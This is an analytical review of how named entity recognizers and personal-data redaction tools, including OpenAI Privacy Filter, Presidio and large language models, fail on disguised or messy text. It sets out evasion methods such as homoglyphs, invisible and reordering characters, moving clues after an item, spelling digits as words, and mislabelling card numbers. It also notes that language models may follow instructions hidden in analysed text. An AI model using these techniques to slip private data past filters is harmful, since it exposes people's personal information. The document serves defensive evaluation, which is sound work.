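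In principle, a defender could certify each token's label separately, since *Hierarchical Randomized Smoothing* (2023) notes that a model with many outputs can be treated as many models with one output each. These certificates are statistical, so the chance of an error grows with the number of tokens. If each certificate has at most a 0.1% chance of being wrong, the chance of any error among 20 tokens is at most 2%. *Localized Randomized Smoothing for Collective Robustness Certification* (2022) describes methods for certifying many outputs together, and *Collective Robustness Certificates* (2023) does this for labels on the points of a network. Such methods can limit how many labels one attack changes, but hiding a single name requires changing very few.

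No such certificate appears to have been tested on a named entity recognizer. Smoothing would probably reduce accuracy, because random replacements can remove the nearby words that identify a name. The defender would also have to exclude replacements that should change the label, such as "rackets" to "guidance". A proof about synonyms does not cover misspellings, unfamiliar names or characters with different codes.

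## How can text that looks normal to a person mislead a recognizer?

An attacker can change the character codes behind a text without changing what a reader sees. Unicode, the standard that almost all modern software uses for text, gives every character a number. A recognizer receives only these numbers, so homoglyphs (characters that look alike), such as the Cyrillic "а" and the Latin "a", are different inputs.

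If the "a" in "Chicago" is Cyrillic, a tokenizer that normally keeps the word whole has no entry for this version and might split it into "Chic", the Cyrillic letter and "go". "Chicago" appeared many times in the recognizer's training data, but these three pieces probably never appeared together. Some tokenizers instead replace the whole word with a marker for unknown words, so the recognizer gets no information about the spelling.

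*Ontological Instability and Statistical Amplification* (2026) tested homoglyphs on a RoBERTa model that detects AI-written text. Replacing 5% of the characters, about 15 per text, let 13% of the texts evade detection. Replacing 20% let 41% through, and replacing more made no further difference. That model classifies a whole text at once, whereas a recognizer labels each name separately, so one altered letter in the right place could be enough to mislead it.

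### Four ways to change the codes

Boucher, Shumailov and colleagues (2021), in *Bad Characters*, divide these attacks into four classes.

| Class | What the attacker does | What the model receives |
|---|---|---|
| Invisible characters | Adds characters that have no width on the screen | Words with extra codes in or between them |
| Homoglyphs | Replaces a letter with a lookalike | Rare or unknown subwords |
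| Reordering | Stores letters in the wrong order and adds control characters that make them display correctly | The letters in the wrong order |
| Deletion | Adds a letter followed by a backspace character | The original text plus the extra letter |

The reordering controls exist because some documents mix scripts that run in different directions, such as English and Arabic.

An invisible character can create a new word. In one of the paper's translation examples, Boucher and colleagues put one after the "a" of "about" in "And I think about my father", and the French translation changed from a correct sentence to one containing "un bout de course". The model had apparently processed "about" as "a" and "bout", which is a French word.

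How a message is transferred determines which changes survive. Most software doesn't copy deleted text to the clipboard, so an attacker who uses deletion codes usually has to submit them directly. *No Tokenizer, Still a Gap* (2026), a study of hidden watermarks in 40 languages, found that copying and pasting removed every invisible character but kept the homoglyphs. *Johnny Still Receives Spam SMS* (2026) reports that both kinds of character survived delivery by SMS and its successor RCS, and that the altered messages looked identical on Android and iOS.

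Criminals were using zero-width characters before researchers tested the method on language models. According to *Fall of Giants* (2021), a security company discovered in late 2018 that phishers were putting these characters into malicious web addresses to get past the filters in Microsoft's Office 365.

### The 2021 test on a recognizer

Boucher and colleagues tested a BERT recognizer trained on CoNLL-2003, then the default recognizer on the model-sharing site Hugging Face. They took the first 500 entries of the CoNLL-2003 test data and used a search program to make up to five changes to each. The program could query the model without limit but had no access to its weights. The most effective class of attack succeeded 90.2% of the time with five changes, and invisible characters had no effect.

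The 90.2% success rate doesn't show how often a name disappeared. The program targeted each of four labels in turn, presumably the four entity types in CoNLL-2003, and the researchers counted a success if at least one token received the target label. An attack targeting "place" therefore succeeded if the recognizer labeled any word in the sentence as a place, so a sentence that already contained a place would count as a success before anyone changed it. The result is still good evidence that an attacker could create false entities or change the types of real ones. The recognizer dates from 2020, so the figure is mainly of historical interest.

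Boucher and colleagues suggest that the invisible characters may have failed because the training data already contained them or because the tokenizer ignored them. Ignoring control characters isn't enough to stop reordering and deletion attacks, though. If a product drops the backspace from a deletion attack, the extra letter stays in the name. Dropping the reordering controls leaves the letters in the wrong order. The product has to carry out these instructions, as a screen would, before removing them.

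The paper's other experiments suggest that an attacker needs less access to the model than the word-replacement searches did. When the task was to decide whether one sentence follows from another, the attack succeeded 80.0% of the time using the model's scores and 79.6% using only the model's final answer. Sentences altered to mislead Google Translate also misled Microsoft's translator, and vice versa.

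### The same failures by accident

Scanners make similar changes without any attacker. The survey *Named Entity Recognition and Classification on Historical Documents* (2021) describes a study that calculated an error rate for each scanned name by dividing the number of character errors by the name's length. An error rate of 0.1, such as one wrong letter in "Villanueva", could halve a recognizer's performance.

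*AnonLFI 2.0* (2025) describes a tool that removes sensitive data from security reports. The tool missed the computer name "servidor-web-01" because the OCR program read dark blue text on a purple background as "seryidor web 01". *Institutional Books* (2026), a paper on cleaning up a large collection of scanned books, reports that OCR programs sometimes insert zero-width spaces, which attackers also use.

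Newer models may cope better with scanning errors in names. In *Multimodal LLMs for OCR, OCR Post-Correction, and Named Entity Recognition* (2025), Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash extracted first and last names from old directories almost as accurately from raw OCR text as from a correct transcription. It did significantly worse on occupations and addresses.

Text also often loses its capitals by accident. *Robust Named Entity Recognition with Truecasing Pretraining* (2019) reports that recognizers with an F1 above 90 on standard English text lost more than 40 points when the text had no capitals. An attacker can get the same effect by typing in lower case, which looks careless rather than suspicious.

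A recognizer can ignore capitals, or a separate program can guess where they belong. *Robustness to Capitalization Errors in Named Entity Recognition* (2019) reports that both methods made recognizers immune to capitalization errors but lowered F1 on normal English news by 5.1 and 6.2 points. Adding training examples with altered capitals was a better compromise. It lowered F1 by 0.1 points on normal Spanish text, 2.5 on Dutch and 2.7 on German, and F1 on normal text was still about 7 points higher than when capitals were ignored.

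Text copied from a form often loses its line breaks and punctuation. Zafar and Nowaczyk tested spaCy and Presidio on this and other kinds of messy text. The table shows the F1 scores.

| Text | spaCy | Presidio |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0.755 | 0.818 |
| Conversational | 0.770 | 0.769 |
| Run together without punctuation | 0.683 | 0.786 |
| English mixed with Spanish | 0.660 | 0.731 |
| Typos | 0.522 | 0.659 |

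In the run-together text, spaCy marked "Kimberly Snyder DVM dob" as one person's name, including a veterinary degree and the abbreviation for "date of birth". Zafar and Nowaczyk counted any overlap with the right type as correct, so their scores don't reflect such errors. This error would only make a redaction tool black out too much text, but it would make a sanctions check look up the wrong name. Across all the messy text, recall for people's names barely changed, from 0.967 to 0.951. Recall for places fell from 0.725 to 0.457, partly because the researchers' software had generated fictional town names such as "Kellieborough".

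People can also mix scripts within a word by mistake. The Cyrillic "С" and the Latin "C" share a key on a standard Russian keyboard, so someone who switches layouts a moment late can start "Chicago" with the Cyrillic letter without noticing.

### What normalization repairs

Unicode defines two kinds of equivalence between characters, as *Data interference* (2025) explains. Canonical equivalents are different ways to encode the same character, such as "é" as one code or as an "e" followed by a separate accent. Compatibility equivalents are looser matches, such as a Gothic-style "T" and an ordinary one. The normalization form NFC merges only canonical equivalents, while NFKC merges both kinds.

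| Alteration | NFC | NFKC | What else could repair it |
|---|---|---|---|
| "é" stored as two codes | Repairs it | Repairs it | Nothing else needed |
| Full-width or Gothic-style letters | No effect | Repairs it | Nothing else needed |
| Cyrillic "а" in an English name | No effect | No effect | A table of lookalikes |
| Zero-width space | No effect | No effect | Deleting it |
| Extra letter and backspace | No effect | No effect | Carrying out the deletion |
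| Reordered letters | No effect | No effect | Restoring the displayed order |

A company that says it "normalizes Unicode" may still be open to all four classes of attack. *Stringalign* (2026), which describes a tool for checking transcriptions, points out that normalization can't give lookalikes the same code. This is by design, since a Cyrillic "а" is a different letter from the Latin "a". *TokSuite* (2025), a comparison of tokenizers, notes that some tokenizers apply no normalization and can end up with two vocabulary entries for "é".

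NFKC, the stronger repair, also loses information. For instance, it turns a superscript 2 into an ordinary 2. The Unicode Consortium, which maintains the standard, recommends NFC for general text and NFKC for restricted uses such as usernames. As with the Saisiyat suffix, running the recognizer on a cleaned copy avoids most of the damage. Deleting zero-width spaces also loses information, because they mark possible word breaks in languages written without spaces, such as Thai and Khmer.

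### Why mapping lookalikes can damage real names

A product can go further by replacing each lookalike with an ordinary Latin letter. The Unicode Consortium publishes a list of lookalikes, which covers about 6,565 characters according to paultendo's *confusables.txt and NFKC disagree on 31 characters*. But the list is meant for detecting suspicious text, and the post quotes the standard's warning that its mappings "should definitely not be used as a normalization of identifiers."

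Replacing lookalike letters with Latin ones defends against attacks on English names, but it can cause misses for people whose names use another script. All four letters of "Сара", the Russian spelling of Sara, look like Latin letters, so the replacement turns the name into "Capa". A Russian recognizer was probably trained on many examples of "Сара", but it now receives a Latin word in the middle of a Russian sentence and may miss the name. If it still marks the word as a name, entity matching will look up the wrong person.

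Converting only words that mix scripts is safer. That would repair "Chicago" spelled with a Cyrillic "а" and leave the Russian name "Сара" (Sara) alone, but it would miss an English name spelled entirely with Cyrillic lookalikes. The surname Capa written that way has the same character codes as "Сара", so only the surrounding text can show which name the writer meant.

The mapping from lookalike characters to standard ones also has to be complete. *Attacking Only Half the Data* (2026), a study of AI-text detectors, used a table of 47 lookalikes, while Unicode's list has 1,861 that map to basic Latin letters, digits and symbols. The table covered every substitution in the test except one, a Cyrillic lookalike for capital "I", so it restored only 31% of the altered documents exactly, although the rest were very close to the originals. An attacker who found this gap could use it in any name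 containing a capital "I".

### Reading the picture instead

A product can avoid these tables by drawing the text as an image and reading it with OCR. In *Bad Characters*, Boucher and colleagues tried this on a translation model. The defence stopped all attacks that used invisible characters, reordering or deletion, and most that used homoglyphs. It also lowered the quality score for unaltered text by 6.2%, because the OCR sometimes misread ordinary words. PiMRef uses the same defence, and hidden characters had no effect on it.

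Two years later, *When Vision Fails* (Boucher, Blessing and colleagues, 2023) showed how to attack the OCR step itself using combining marks, which are separate codes that add an accent to the letter before them. A search program chose up to five marks per sentence. When the OCR model TrOCR read the text first, the accuracy of a toxic-comment classifier fell from 87.6% to 31.8%. A translation model that works directly from images, without an OCR step, also dropped from 57.9 to 24.5 on a 100-point quality scale.

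These changes are visible, but people can still read the text. The researchers showed 194 people six altered comments that the classifier had misclassified, and between 94% and 99% judged each one correctly. They didn't test a recognizer, but one that is given TrOCR's output would probably make mistakes too, because the names would be misspelled.

*When Vision Fails* recommends deleting combining marks before drawing the text. A filter that runs after NFC will miss many of them, because NFC merges them with their letters into single codes. Splitting every accented letter first lets the filter catch all the marks, but it also turns "Muñoz" into "Munoz". That may not matter much to a recognizer, but it matters more to entity matching, since Dũng and Dung are different Vietnamese names. Training the OCR model on accented text would avoid deleting anything, but the model might then learn to read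 characters that people can't.

OCR mistakes can also cause false alarms. In *WebPII* (2026), a test on screenshots of shopping sites, OCR misread footers and company names, and the language model checking the text flagged them as sensitive.

### A redaction tool that normalizes first

Negi and Beshane (2026) tested how much normalization helps a redaction tool. Their prototype, *PerceptFence*, removes private data from a shared screen before an AI assistant sees it. It applies NFKC, maps lookalikes to ordinary letters, ignores spaces between digits, and then searches for patterns such as card numbers. Negi and Beshane compared it with Presidio running spaCy's small English model on 2,400 altered pieces of text. The table shows the share of hidden items that each tool removed.

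| Alteration | PerceptFence | Presidio |
|---|---|---|
| Digits split up | 0.828 | 0.183 |
| Homoglyphs | 0.650 | 0.212 |
| Full-width letters | 0.588 | 0.235 |
| Zero-width characters | 0.526 | 0.391 |
| Reordered text | 0.087 | 0.263 |
| All eleven kinds | 0.398 | 0.260 |

The overall scores aren't a fair comparison, because many of the items were passwords or hostile instructions, which Presidio isn't designed to find. Split digits are the fairest test, since both tools look for card and social security numbers. But Negi and Beshane acknowledge that Presidio doesn't try to rejoin separated digits, so the gap between the tools on this test measures how much that one step helps.

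PerceptFence missed 41% of the items written in full-width letters, even though NFKC should restore those letters perfectly. The rules that search the repaired text are probably responsible. Negi and Beshane wrote both the tool and the attacks, and the attacks didn't adapt to the tool's responses, so a determined attacker would probably evade it more often.

None of these items was a person's name, but the second test did include names. It used 480 artificial screens like those a software developer might share. The researchers blurred some of them to imitate video compression and read them all with OCR. PerceptFence, with extra rules written for such screens, removed 889 of 968 private items (91.8%), compared with 58.1% for Presidio. On three types of screen not used in writing the rules, it removed 97.4% of private items. It also deleted useful information there, including the name of a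 stored secret (not the secret itself) in all 50 places where it appeared.

The 968 items exclude another 592 that OCR had garbled too badly for the scoring program to recover. One wrong letter in the middle of a name could exclude it, even though a person would still recognize the name. Nobody had disguised the text on these screens, so the test measures resistance to OCR errors, not to attacks.

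Presidio removed more of the people's names than PerceptFence did, 73.3% compared with 49.2%. Unlike a card number, which has a fixed pattern, a name can be almost any word, and PerceptFence has no general way to find one without a label such as "Customer" beside it. Normalization can restore the spelling of a disguised name, but the product still needs a recognizer to find it. Negi and Beshane did not test running Presidio on text that PerceptFence had already repaired, which would be an obvious next step.

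## How well do current redaction models handle unusual text?

Presidio combines fixed patterns with a general-purpose recognizer, and both parts rely on fairly ordinary text. Newer redaction models learn all their categories from examples, so they might handle odd layouts and spellings better. OpenAI Privacy Filter, released in April 2026, is a good test case. De Bourcy and colleagues published results from tests designed to make it fail, and several other groups have tested it since.

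The filter looks for eight kinds of item: people's names, postal addresses, email addresses, phone numbers, web addresses, dates, account numbers, and secrets such as passwords. OpenAI wants it to mark only those that identify a private person, so a company's switchboard number should stay visible.

OpenAI built its filter from a language model that reads from left to right, changing it so that each token can also draw on the text after it. In each of the model's eight layers, a token has a window of 257 tokens, made up of itself and 128 on either side. Information can travel further by passing from one layer to the next, but at most 8 × 128 = 1,024 tokens in either direction. So although the filter accepts documents of up to 128,000 tokens, a sentence more than 1,024 tokens away from a name can't affect the name's scores.

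The filter's Viterbi decoder has six settings that raise or lower the scores for moves such as starting a span or staying outside one. A company can use them to favour recall or precision.

### The benchmark score

The filter had a precision of 0.940, a recall of 0.980 and an F1 of 0.960, counted by token, on PII-Masking-300k, a large collection of artificial texts in six languages. Its F1 was 0.926 when counted by whole span.

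De Bourcy and colleagues argue that the collection's labels are incomplete. When the filter marked a span that had no label, they used another model, GPT-5.4, to check whether it was personal data. GPT-5.4 classified about 10,000 of these spans as personal data, and human reviewers agreed with all 100 decisions they checked. Excluding those 10,000 spans from the count raised token F1 to 0.974. This correction seems fair, but it only covered spans the filter had marked, so it couldn't reveal names that both the filter and the labels had missed. The true recall may be somewhat lower than 0.98.

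Some of the existing labels are also doubtful. Hsu and Berlin (2026), in *Broad and Efficient PII Detection with Unified Labels*, examined a later version of the collection, with 500,000 texts. In one text, "Don't forget to bring your YV9022888!", the code is labeled as a passport number. They had a language model relabel the texts under a definition that requires some evidence in the context. The model rejected most of the original labels in five categories, including passports and credit cards. Two other models agreed with it in about 70% of a sample of the disputed cases. A recognizer can score well on such examples by marking anything that looks like an identifier, but this would cause false alarms in a document full of part numbers.

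### Clues before and after the item

To measure how much the filter relies on context, de Bourcy and colleagues wrote about 1,200 short English examples of each of three kinds. The first kind has a clue before the item ("This is my home landline number: 442 222 47571"), the second has the clue after it ("442 222 47571 is my home landline number"), and the third has only the number. The table shows recall.

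| Item | Clue before | Clue after | No clue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Email address | 1.000 | 0.974 | 0.962 |
| Account number | 1.000 | 0.916 | 0.797 |
| Person's name | 0.994 | 0.955 | 0.885 |
| Web address | 0.942 | 0.872 | 0.835 |
| Phone number | 0.919 | 0.574 | 0.318 |
| Date | 0.894 | 0.496 | 0.220 |
| Password or other secret | 0.708 | 0.416 | 0.361 |
| Postal address | 0.414 | 0.368 | 0.214 |
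| All items | 0.863 | 0.705 | 0.584 |

The results without a clue are hard to judge, because a bare string of digits could be a part number, which a filter for private data could reasonably leave alone. The results with the clue after the item are more worrying. The filter missed 43% of those phone numbers, although the clue "is my home landline number" clearly identified them and was well inside the filter's window.

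De Bourcy and colleagues don't explain the difference. One likely cause is the model's original left-to-right training, in which it learned to interpret each token using only the text before it. Forms and emails also usually put the label first ("Phone: ..."), so the training data probably contained fewer examples with the label after the number. Someone who wants to get a phone number past the filter can therefore change the word order, without using strange characters or misspellings.

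### Unusual formats

Another set of tests changes how the item itself looks.

| Change | Examples | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unusual spacing | 270 | 0.699 | 0.631 |
| Digits written as words | 156 | 0.715 | 0.674 |
| Phonetic alphabet ("charlie", "oscar") | 115 | 0.273 | 0.694 |
| Line breaks inside the item | 219 | 0.453 | 0.812 |
| Substituted symbols, such as lookalike characters | 247 | 0.824 | 0.907 |
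| Symbol replaced by an emoji | 31 | 0.906 | 0.935 |
| Very short names, such as "J. Lin" | 24 | 0.885 | 0.958 |
| Word replaced by an emoji | 46 | 0.949 | 0.962 |
| "[dot]" or "at" in web and email addresses | 85 | 0.561 | 0.976 |

Recall falls when personal data is altered so that it no longer looks like personal data. A number written as "two six eight" consists of ordinary English words, which are almost never labeled as personal data in training. Extra spaces split a password into short fragments, and the filter may mark only some of them, leaving the rest readable. Spacing also affects pattern matching. In Zafar and Nowaczyk's tests, odd spacing and missing separators reduced Presidio's recall for credit card numbers from 0.900 on clean text to 0.700 on messy text.

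Precision falls when the pieces of a broken-up identifier look like something else, such as names. In one of de Bourcy and colleagues' examples, line breaks split the address of a LinkedIn profile, and the filter marked "marissa" and "carter-1987" as two people. The phonetic alphabet lowers precision further because Charlie, Oscar and Mike are common names. Nearly three quarters of the spans the filter marked in that test were wrong.

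A tool that masks every category would still mask "marissa" and "carter-1987" despite the wrong label. The error matters mainly in products that treat categories differently, for instance by blocking account numbers but only logging names.

Lookalike characters had much less effect in OpenAI's examples than in the 2021 attack on a BERT recognizer. But that attack searched for the most damaging changes, while OpenAI's examples are fixed.

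The formats are also hard to compare, because the tests don't include the same items in their normal form. The "[dot]" test contains only email and web addresses, which the filter finds easily anyway, while spelled-out digits occur mainly in phone and account numbers. Some samples are also very small. If each of the 24 short names counts once, a recall of 0.958 means the filter missed one, and its true recall on such names could plausibly be from 80% to 99%.

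### Misleading descriptions and distant definitions

In 178 further examples, the text describes a piece of personal information as something harmless. Recall was 0.687 and precision was 0.728. One example describes an email address as the title of a painting, but a reader should still recognize it as an email address. Another describes a gift card's account number as a "dice-roll sequence", and a person who read only that sentence couldn't tell that it was an account number.

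The right answer in such cases depends on the product's rules. Hsu and Berlin tell their labelling model to ignore a number formatted like a credit card number if it is described as an order number. That avoids many false alarms, but an employee smuggling out card numbers could call them order numbers. A checksum is a better defence here than more context, because every valid card number passes it, however the number is described, while only about one in ten random numbers does.

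A clue can also be too far from the private information to help. De Bourcy and colleagues give an example in which a user explains that "marigold" will stand for an electricity account number, then gives the number only after a long stretch of other text. Recall fell as the distance grew. They suggest that the training data contained too few such examples. More examples might help at short distances, but beyond 1,024 tokens the filter has to rely on the number's appearance and the words near it.

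### Other languages

De Bourcy and colleagues also tested the filter on artificial texts in 13 languages that PII-Masking-300k does not cover. Recall ranged from 0.801 in Hausa to 0.931 in Portuguese, compared with 0.937 to 0.969 in the benchmark's six languages.

They then repeated the test with the clue before the item in 11 of these languages. Recall ranged from 0.715 in Turkish to 0.821 in Korean, and they report 0.956 for English. But their earlier breakdown by category lists 0.863 for what appears to be the same set of 1,181 English examples, and they don't explain the discrepancy. If the lower figure is right, recall in Korean is only about four points lower than in English.

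Uppala (2026) tested OpenAI Privacy Filter on 32 benchmarks in 14 languages and found much larger differences. Its F1 on people's names in MultiCoNER, a collection of general text, was 0.397 in English, 0.038 in Persian and 0.027 in Ukrainian. Uppala advises against using the filter for non-Latin scripts.

That advice is a sensible precaution, but the evidence that script causes the low scores is weak. Most of the scripts are represented by a single language. Italian and Portuguese, which use Latin letters, scored only 0.05 and 0.07, while Hindi scored 0.268, above the average for languages in Latin script. The number of subwords per word doesn't explain the pattern either, since Hindi words split into more pieces than Persian ones.

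Many people named in encyclopedic text are public figures, whom the filter should ignore. This could lower the scores in every language, but it doesn't explain why English did about 15 times better than Ukrainian. Uneven training data is the most likely reason.

### How the filter compares with Presidio

Uppala also ran Presidio on the English benchmarks. The table counts only exact matches of whole spans.

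| Text | Filter precision | Filter recall | Filter F1 | Presidio F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PII-Masking-300k | 0.862 | 0.849 | 0.855 | 0.431 |
| Customer support | 0.462 | 0.841 | 0.596 | 0.430 |
| Nemotron-PII (mixed documents) | 0.464 | 0.704 | 0.559 | 0.438 |
| Financial documents | 0.638 | 0.490 | 0.554 | 0.388 |
| Medical consultations (SPY) | 0.324 | 0.818 | 0.464 | 0.273 |
| Legal questions (SPY) | 0.314 | 0.814 | 0.453 | 0.285 |
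| CoNLL-2003 news | 0.608 | 0.534 | 0.569 | 0.391 |
| MultiCoNER | 0.677 | 0.281 | 0.397 | 0.497 |

The filter did better than Presidio on every test except MultiCoNER, where Presidio's spaCy recognizer had the advantage of looking for the names of both public figures and private people. The filter's focus on private people makes it a poor choice for sanctions screening, where the most important names may belong to public figures.

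Uppala reports an F1 of 0.855 on PII-Masking-300k, well below the 0.926 that OpenAI reports for whole spans. Uppala used a sample of 2,000 texts and doesn't describe cleaning the labels, while OpenAI used rules to correct some labels before calculating even its lower score.

The SPY results show how much such choices matter. De Bourcy and colleagues report a token F1 of 0.545 on SPY. Zaratiana, Lewis and Hurn-Maloney (2026), who developed a competing model, report in *GLiNER2-PII* that the filter's span F1 scores on the collection's two halves are 0.360 and 0.386. SPY labels only the personal data of the person who wrote the text, so a tool that also masks the name of the writer's doctor loses precision, even though most companies would want that name masked.

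Retraining on 10% of SPY's training data raised the filter's token F1 to 0.962. Some of that gain probably came from learning SPY's unusual labelling rule, so the filter may not have become much better at finding names.

### Combining patterns with a recognizer

Patterns are a useful complement to a model like the filter, because they find a normally written phone number wherever the clue appears. *Redacting Personal Data* (Yashwant, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) compared four designs on 100 artificial resumes containing 900 personal items. All four also searched for the applicant's name, which the system already had.

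| Design | Items found | Median time per resume |
|---|---|---|
| Patterns only | 88.9% | 0.20 ms |
| Presidio with some extra patterns | 100% | 37.59 ms |
| Presidio for names, patterns for the rest | 100% | 30.23 ms |
| spaCy's recognizer for names, patterns for the rest | 100% | 13.48 ms |

The patterns missed the names of all 100 people whom applicants had listed as references, but they missed nothing else. Adding a recognizer fixed this, and even the slowest design added only 0.41% to the time of a typical request to a large language model.

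But the perfect scores rest on very little evidence. The resumes share one layout, and the generator chose the references' names from only five options. The patterns and the search for the applicant's name handled everything else, so the test mainly shows that spaCy could find those five names. Yashwant and colleagues expect all the designs to miss items in messy real text.

All four designs also correctly left the 600 business terms readable. The designs with a recognizer needed a list of words not to redact, because spaCy had mistaken "jack" in "pallet jack" for a person. Another company would need its own list.

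Each approach can catch some items that the other misses. Zafar and Nowaczyk found that Presidio's patterns missed email addresses written like "john at gmail dot com", while the filter found almost all the similarly disguised addresses in OpenAI's test. A product that masks whatever either tool finds will miss only the items that both miss, but it will also have the false alarms of both.

### Artificial tests and real documents

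GPT models wrote the sentences for OpenAI's stress tests. Artificial examples are good for comparisons, such as between clues before and after an item, because the rest of the sentence can stay simple. They can also prove that a weakness exists, because a filter that misses a clearly described phone number has failed even if the number is fictional.

These tests can't measure how often the filter fails in practice, because nobody knows how many people write phone numbers in words. *REDACT* (2026), another artificial benchmark, acknowledges that how well results on synthetic data match those on real data hasn't been measured yet. Related GPT models also labelled some of the filter's training data. OpenAI didn't train the filter on data generated in the same way as the tests, but text from similar models may still be easier for it to handle than text from people.

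A developer also decides which weaknesses to test. OpenAI deserves credit for publishing several poor results, but its list of formats omits invisible characters and reordered text. Good results are therefore weaker evidence about security than bad ones.

Real documents are also longer. *RedactionBench* (Brynjólfsson, Jayakrishnan and colleagues, 2026) contains 200 hand-labelled documents, about half of them based on real ones. Its typical document has 108 labelled items, compared with three in a typical English text from the PII-Masking collection. If a tool has a 98% chance of finding each item and its misses are independent, it will leave at least one item readable in 6% of texts with three items and 89% of those with 108. The filter scored 0.58 out of 1 on this benchmark, which penalizes both missed and excessive redaction.

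Results for whole documents can look alarming for this reason. The filter missed at least one name in 66.6% of the police cases in *Algorithm Validation as a Policy Audit* (2026). Even the best system tested in *LeakageBench* (2026) left critical personal data visible on 96.8% of the scanned pages that contained any.

### What it costs to catch more

A company can lower the filter's detection threshold by giving the decoder a bonus for starting a span. Take a simplified case in which a single word is a name with probability p and otherwise nothing. With a bonus of b, the decoder marks the word when:

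ln p + b > ln(1 − p), which is the same as p > 1 / (1 + eᵇ)

A bonus of 1 lowers the threshold from 0.50 to 0.27, and a bonus of 2 lowers it to 0.12. Either bonus would mask a name that scores 0.30, but it would also mask every ordinary word that scores above the new threshold. Because ordinary words greatly outnumber names, the number of harmless words masked grows quickly. In a document with 100 names and 10,000 other words, a change that catches five more names and masks 1% of the other words hides 100 harmless words, or 20 for each extra name.

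A lower threshold also does little for items that score close to zero, as many spelled-out digits may. De Bourcy and colleagues give only one result for each format, so it isn't clear how much of the lost recall a lower threshold could restore.

In some tools the score threshold hardly matters. *Hardening x402* (2026), a paper on removing personal data from payment records, varied the threshold from 0.3 to 0.7, and F1 changed only from 0.899 to 0.898. Every pattern match had a fixed score of 0.85, and the names that spaCy found also scored above the threshold. Lowering it further couldn't recover names that spaCy had missed.

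Hsu and Berlin set each tool's thresholds so that it wrongly flagged any given category in at most 0.1% of 100,000 real chatbot conversations. At those thresholds, Privacy Filter detected 94.8% of the texts with phone numbers in one benchmark and 86.6% in another. This method is better than tuning on artificial text alone because the false alarms come from the kind of messages a product would receive.

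Excessive redaction can make a text useless. *Utility-Preserving De-Identification for Math Tutoring* (2026) examined transcripts that a company had redacted with Presidio. Of 4,648 messages with redactions, 65% had lost text that wasn't personal data, often in passages full of numbers. The same system left 159 names readable despite redacting so heavily. In the sample email in OpenAI's announcement of Privacy Filter, a product's launch date and a project file's number are also redacted, although neither obviously identifies a person.

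People also disagree about how much a tool should hide. When Brynjólfsson and colleagues asked 85 people to redact documents, the participants matched the benchmark's labels for 89.4% of the items that were always sensitive, but for only 47.7% of the context-dependent ones. Adjusting a tool's threshold can't resolve that disagreement, so a company has to decide what counts as personal data before it can tell whether its tool removes too much.

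## Are large language models harder to mislead than dedicated recognizers?

A company can tell a large language model in ordinary words what it counts as personal data, without training a new recognizer. The strongest language models also find partial names and sensitive details that most dedicated recognizers miss, but small ones often do worse than dedicated recognizers. Unlike dedicated recognizers, language models of any size may follow instructions in the text they are analysing.

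### How a language model extracts names

A dedicated recognizer gives every token a label from a fixed list. A language model receives a prompt containing both the instructions and the text, and writes its answer one subword at a time. For the sentence about Jane Villanueva, it might copy the sentence with brackets around each name, or list the names with their types.

The categories a large language model looks for can be changed just by writing a new prompt. *Institution-Specific LLM Prompting Recovers PHI That De-identification Systems and Their Gold Standards Both Miss* (2026) tested prompts written for a Texas children's hospital on 100 notes from its cancer service, without training any model. As its title reports, the prompts recovered health identifiers that were missing even from the answer keys. A benchmark that doesn't correct its answer key would count such finds as false alarms.

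The model also reads the whole text before it starts to answer, so in principle it can use a clue that comes after a phone number, or an explanation several pages earlier, both of which caused trouble for OpenAI Privacy Filter.

The drawback is that the model writes its answer as new text, so it can leave a name out, change its spelling or add one that was never there. In an example from *PRvL* (Garza, Kotal and colleagues, 2025), a model rewrote "Thank you for your interest" with a masked name added at the end. A product also has to match each name in the answer to its place in the original. *Assessment of Generative Named Entity Recognition* compared five ways of writing the answer, using eight open models with about 3 to 9 billion parameters. The table gives their average F1 on CoNLL-2003 and OntoNotes after training on each collection.

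| What the model writes | Average F1 |
|---|---|
| The sentence with names in brackets | 91.9 |
| The sentence with names in XML tags | 91.7 |
| A list of names, saying which occurrence of the name each one is | 91.2 |
| A list of names grouped by type | 90.8 |
| A list of names with their character positions | 53.9 |

Language models process subwords, so they are bad at counting characters. A common solution, which *REDACT* uses, is to ignore any positions the model gives and search the original text for each name it returns. An attacker could exploit this by misspelling a name. If the text says "Vilanueva" and the model corrects the spelling in its answer, the search finds nothing and the name stays in the document, even though the model recognized it. The same could happen if the model replaces a lookalike character with an ordinary letter.

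It isn't clear how often models return names that are absent from the input. In a breakdown of one trained model's errors on CoNLL-2003, none were of this kind, but the dataset consists of edited news stories, which contain little for a model to correct.

### Fewer missed names, more wrong types

With training and a suitable output format, language models are about as accurate as the best dedicated recognizers on ordinary text. In *Assessment of Generative Named Entity Recognition*, Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters reached an F1 of 93.9 on CoNLL-2003 and 91.3 on OntoNotes, while the best dedicated recognizers reached 93.6 and 92.1. On GENIA, a collection of biomedical text, the best language model trailed the best dedicated recognizer by four points.

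The two approaches make different mistakes, however. The table compares the Llama model with BERT-MRC, a dedicated recognizer, on CoNLL-2003.

| Share of each system's errors | BERT-MRC | Llama 3.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Missed the name completely | 45.5% | 13.7% |
| Gave it the wrong type | 29.0% | 38.2% |
| Marked something that isn't an entity | 11.1% | 25.2% |

Llama and BERT-MRC have similar overall F1 scores, so Llama probably missed well under half as many names as BERT-MRC did. That is an advantage for a redaction tool that masks names of every type.

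Some of the types counted as wrong are also debatable. Llama marked "Permian" in "Permian cash prices" as a place, but the collection's rules put adjectives formed from place names in a miscellaneous category.

A language model may have seen CoNLL-2003 in its original training data, so the researchers checked whether the models were reciting answers from memory. The models did much worse with only five worked examples in the prompt than after further training. Replacing labels such as "person" with arbitrary letters changed the trained models' average F1 by less than 0.2 points. The results were similar on a corrected version of the collection that is less likely to have been in the original training data.

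The models could still be relying on familiar names. They trained on thousands of sentences with the new letters, so they could have learned that "Clinton" is now a B. A better test would combine the arbitrary letters with names the models had never seen.

### Sensitive details and partial names

*REDACT* compares language models with redaction tools on a much wider range of personal data. Its 13,427 artificial records cover 51 types of information in 25 languages. It tests five systems on 1,000 of them, 40 in each language.

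They also sorted the information by sensitivity. The most sensitive level includes religion, health, sexual orientation, political party, criminal offences and dates of birth. Names, email addresses and account numbers are in the middle, and cities and job titles are at the bottom. In the table's first column of scores, a prediction counts as correct if it has the right type and overlaps the right span at all.

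| System | F1, any overlap | F1, exact span | Recall on the most sensitive items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Presidio | 0.195 | 0.145 | 0.07 |
| GLiNER | 0.320 | 0.293 | 0.42 |
| OpenAI Privacy Filter | 0.512 | 0.171 | 0.57 |
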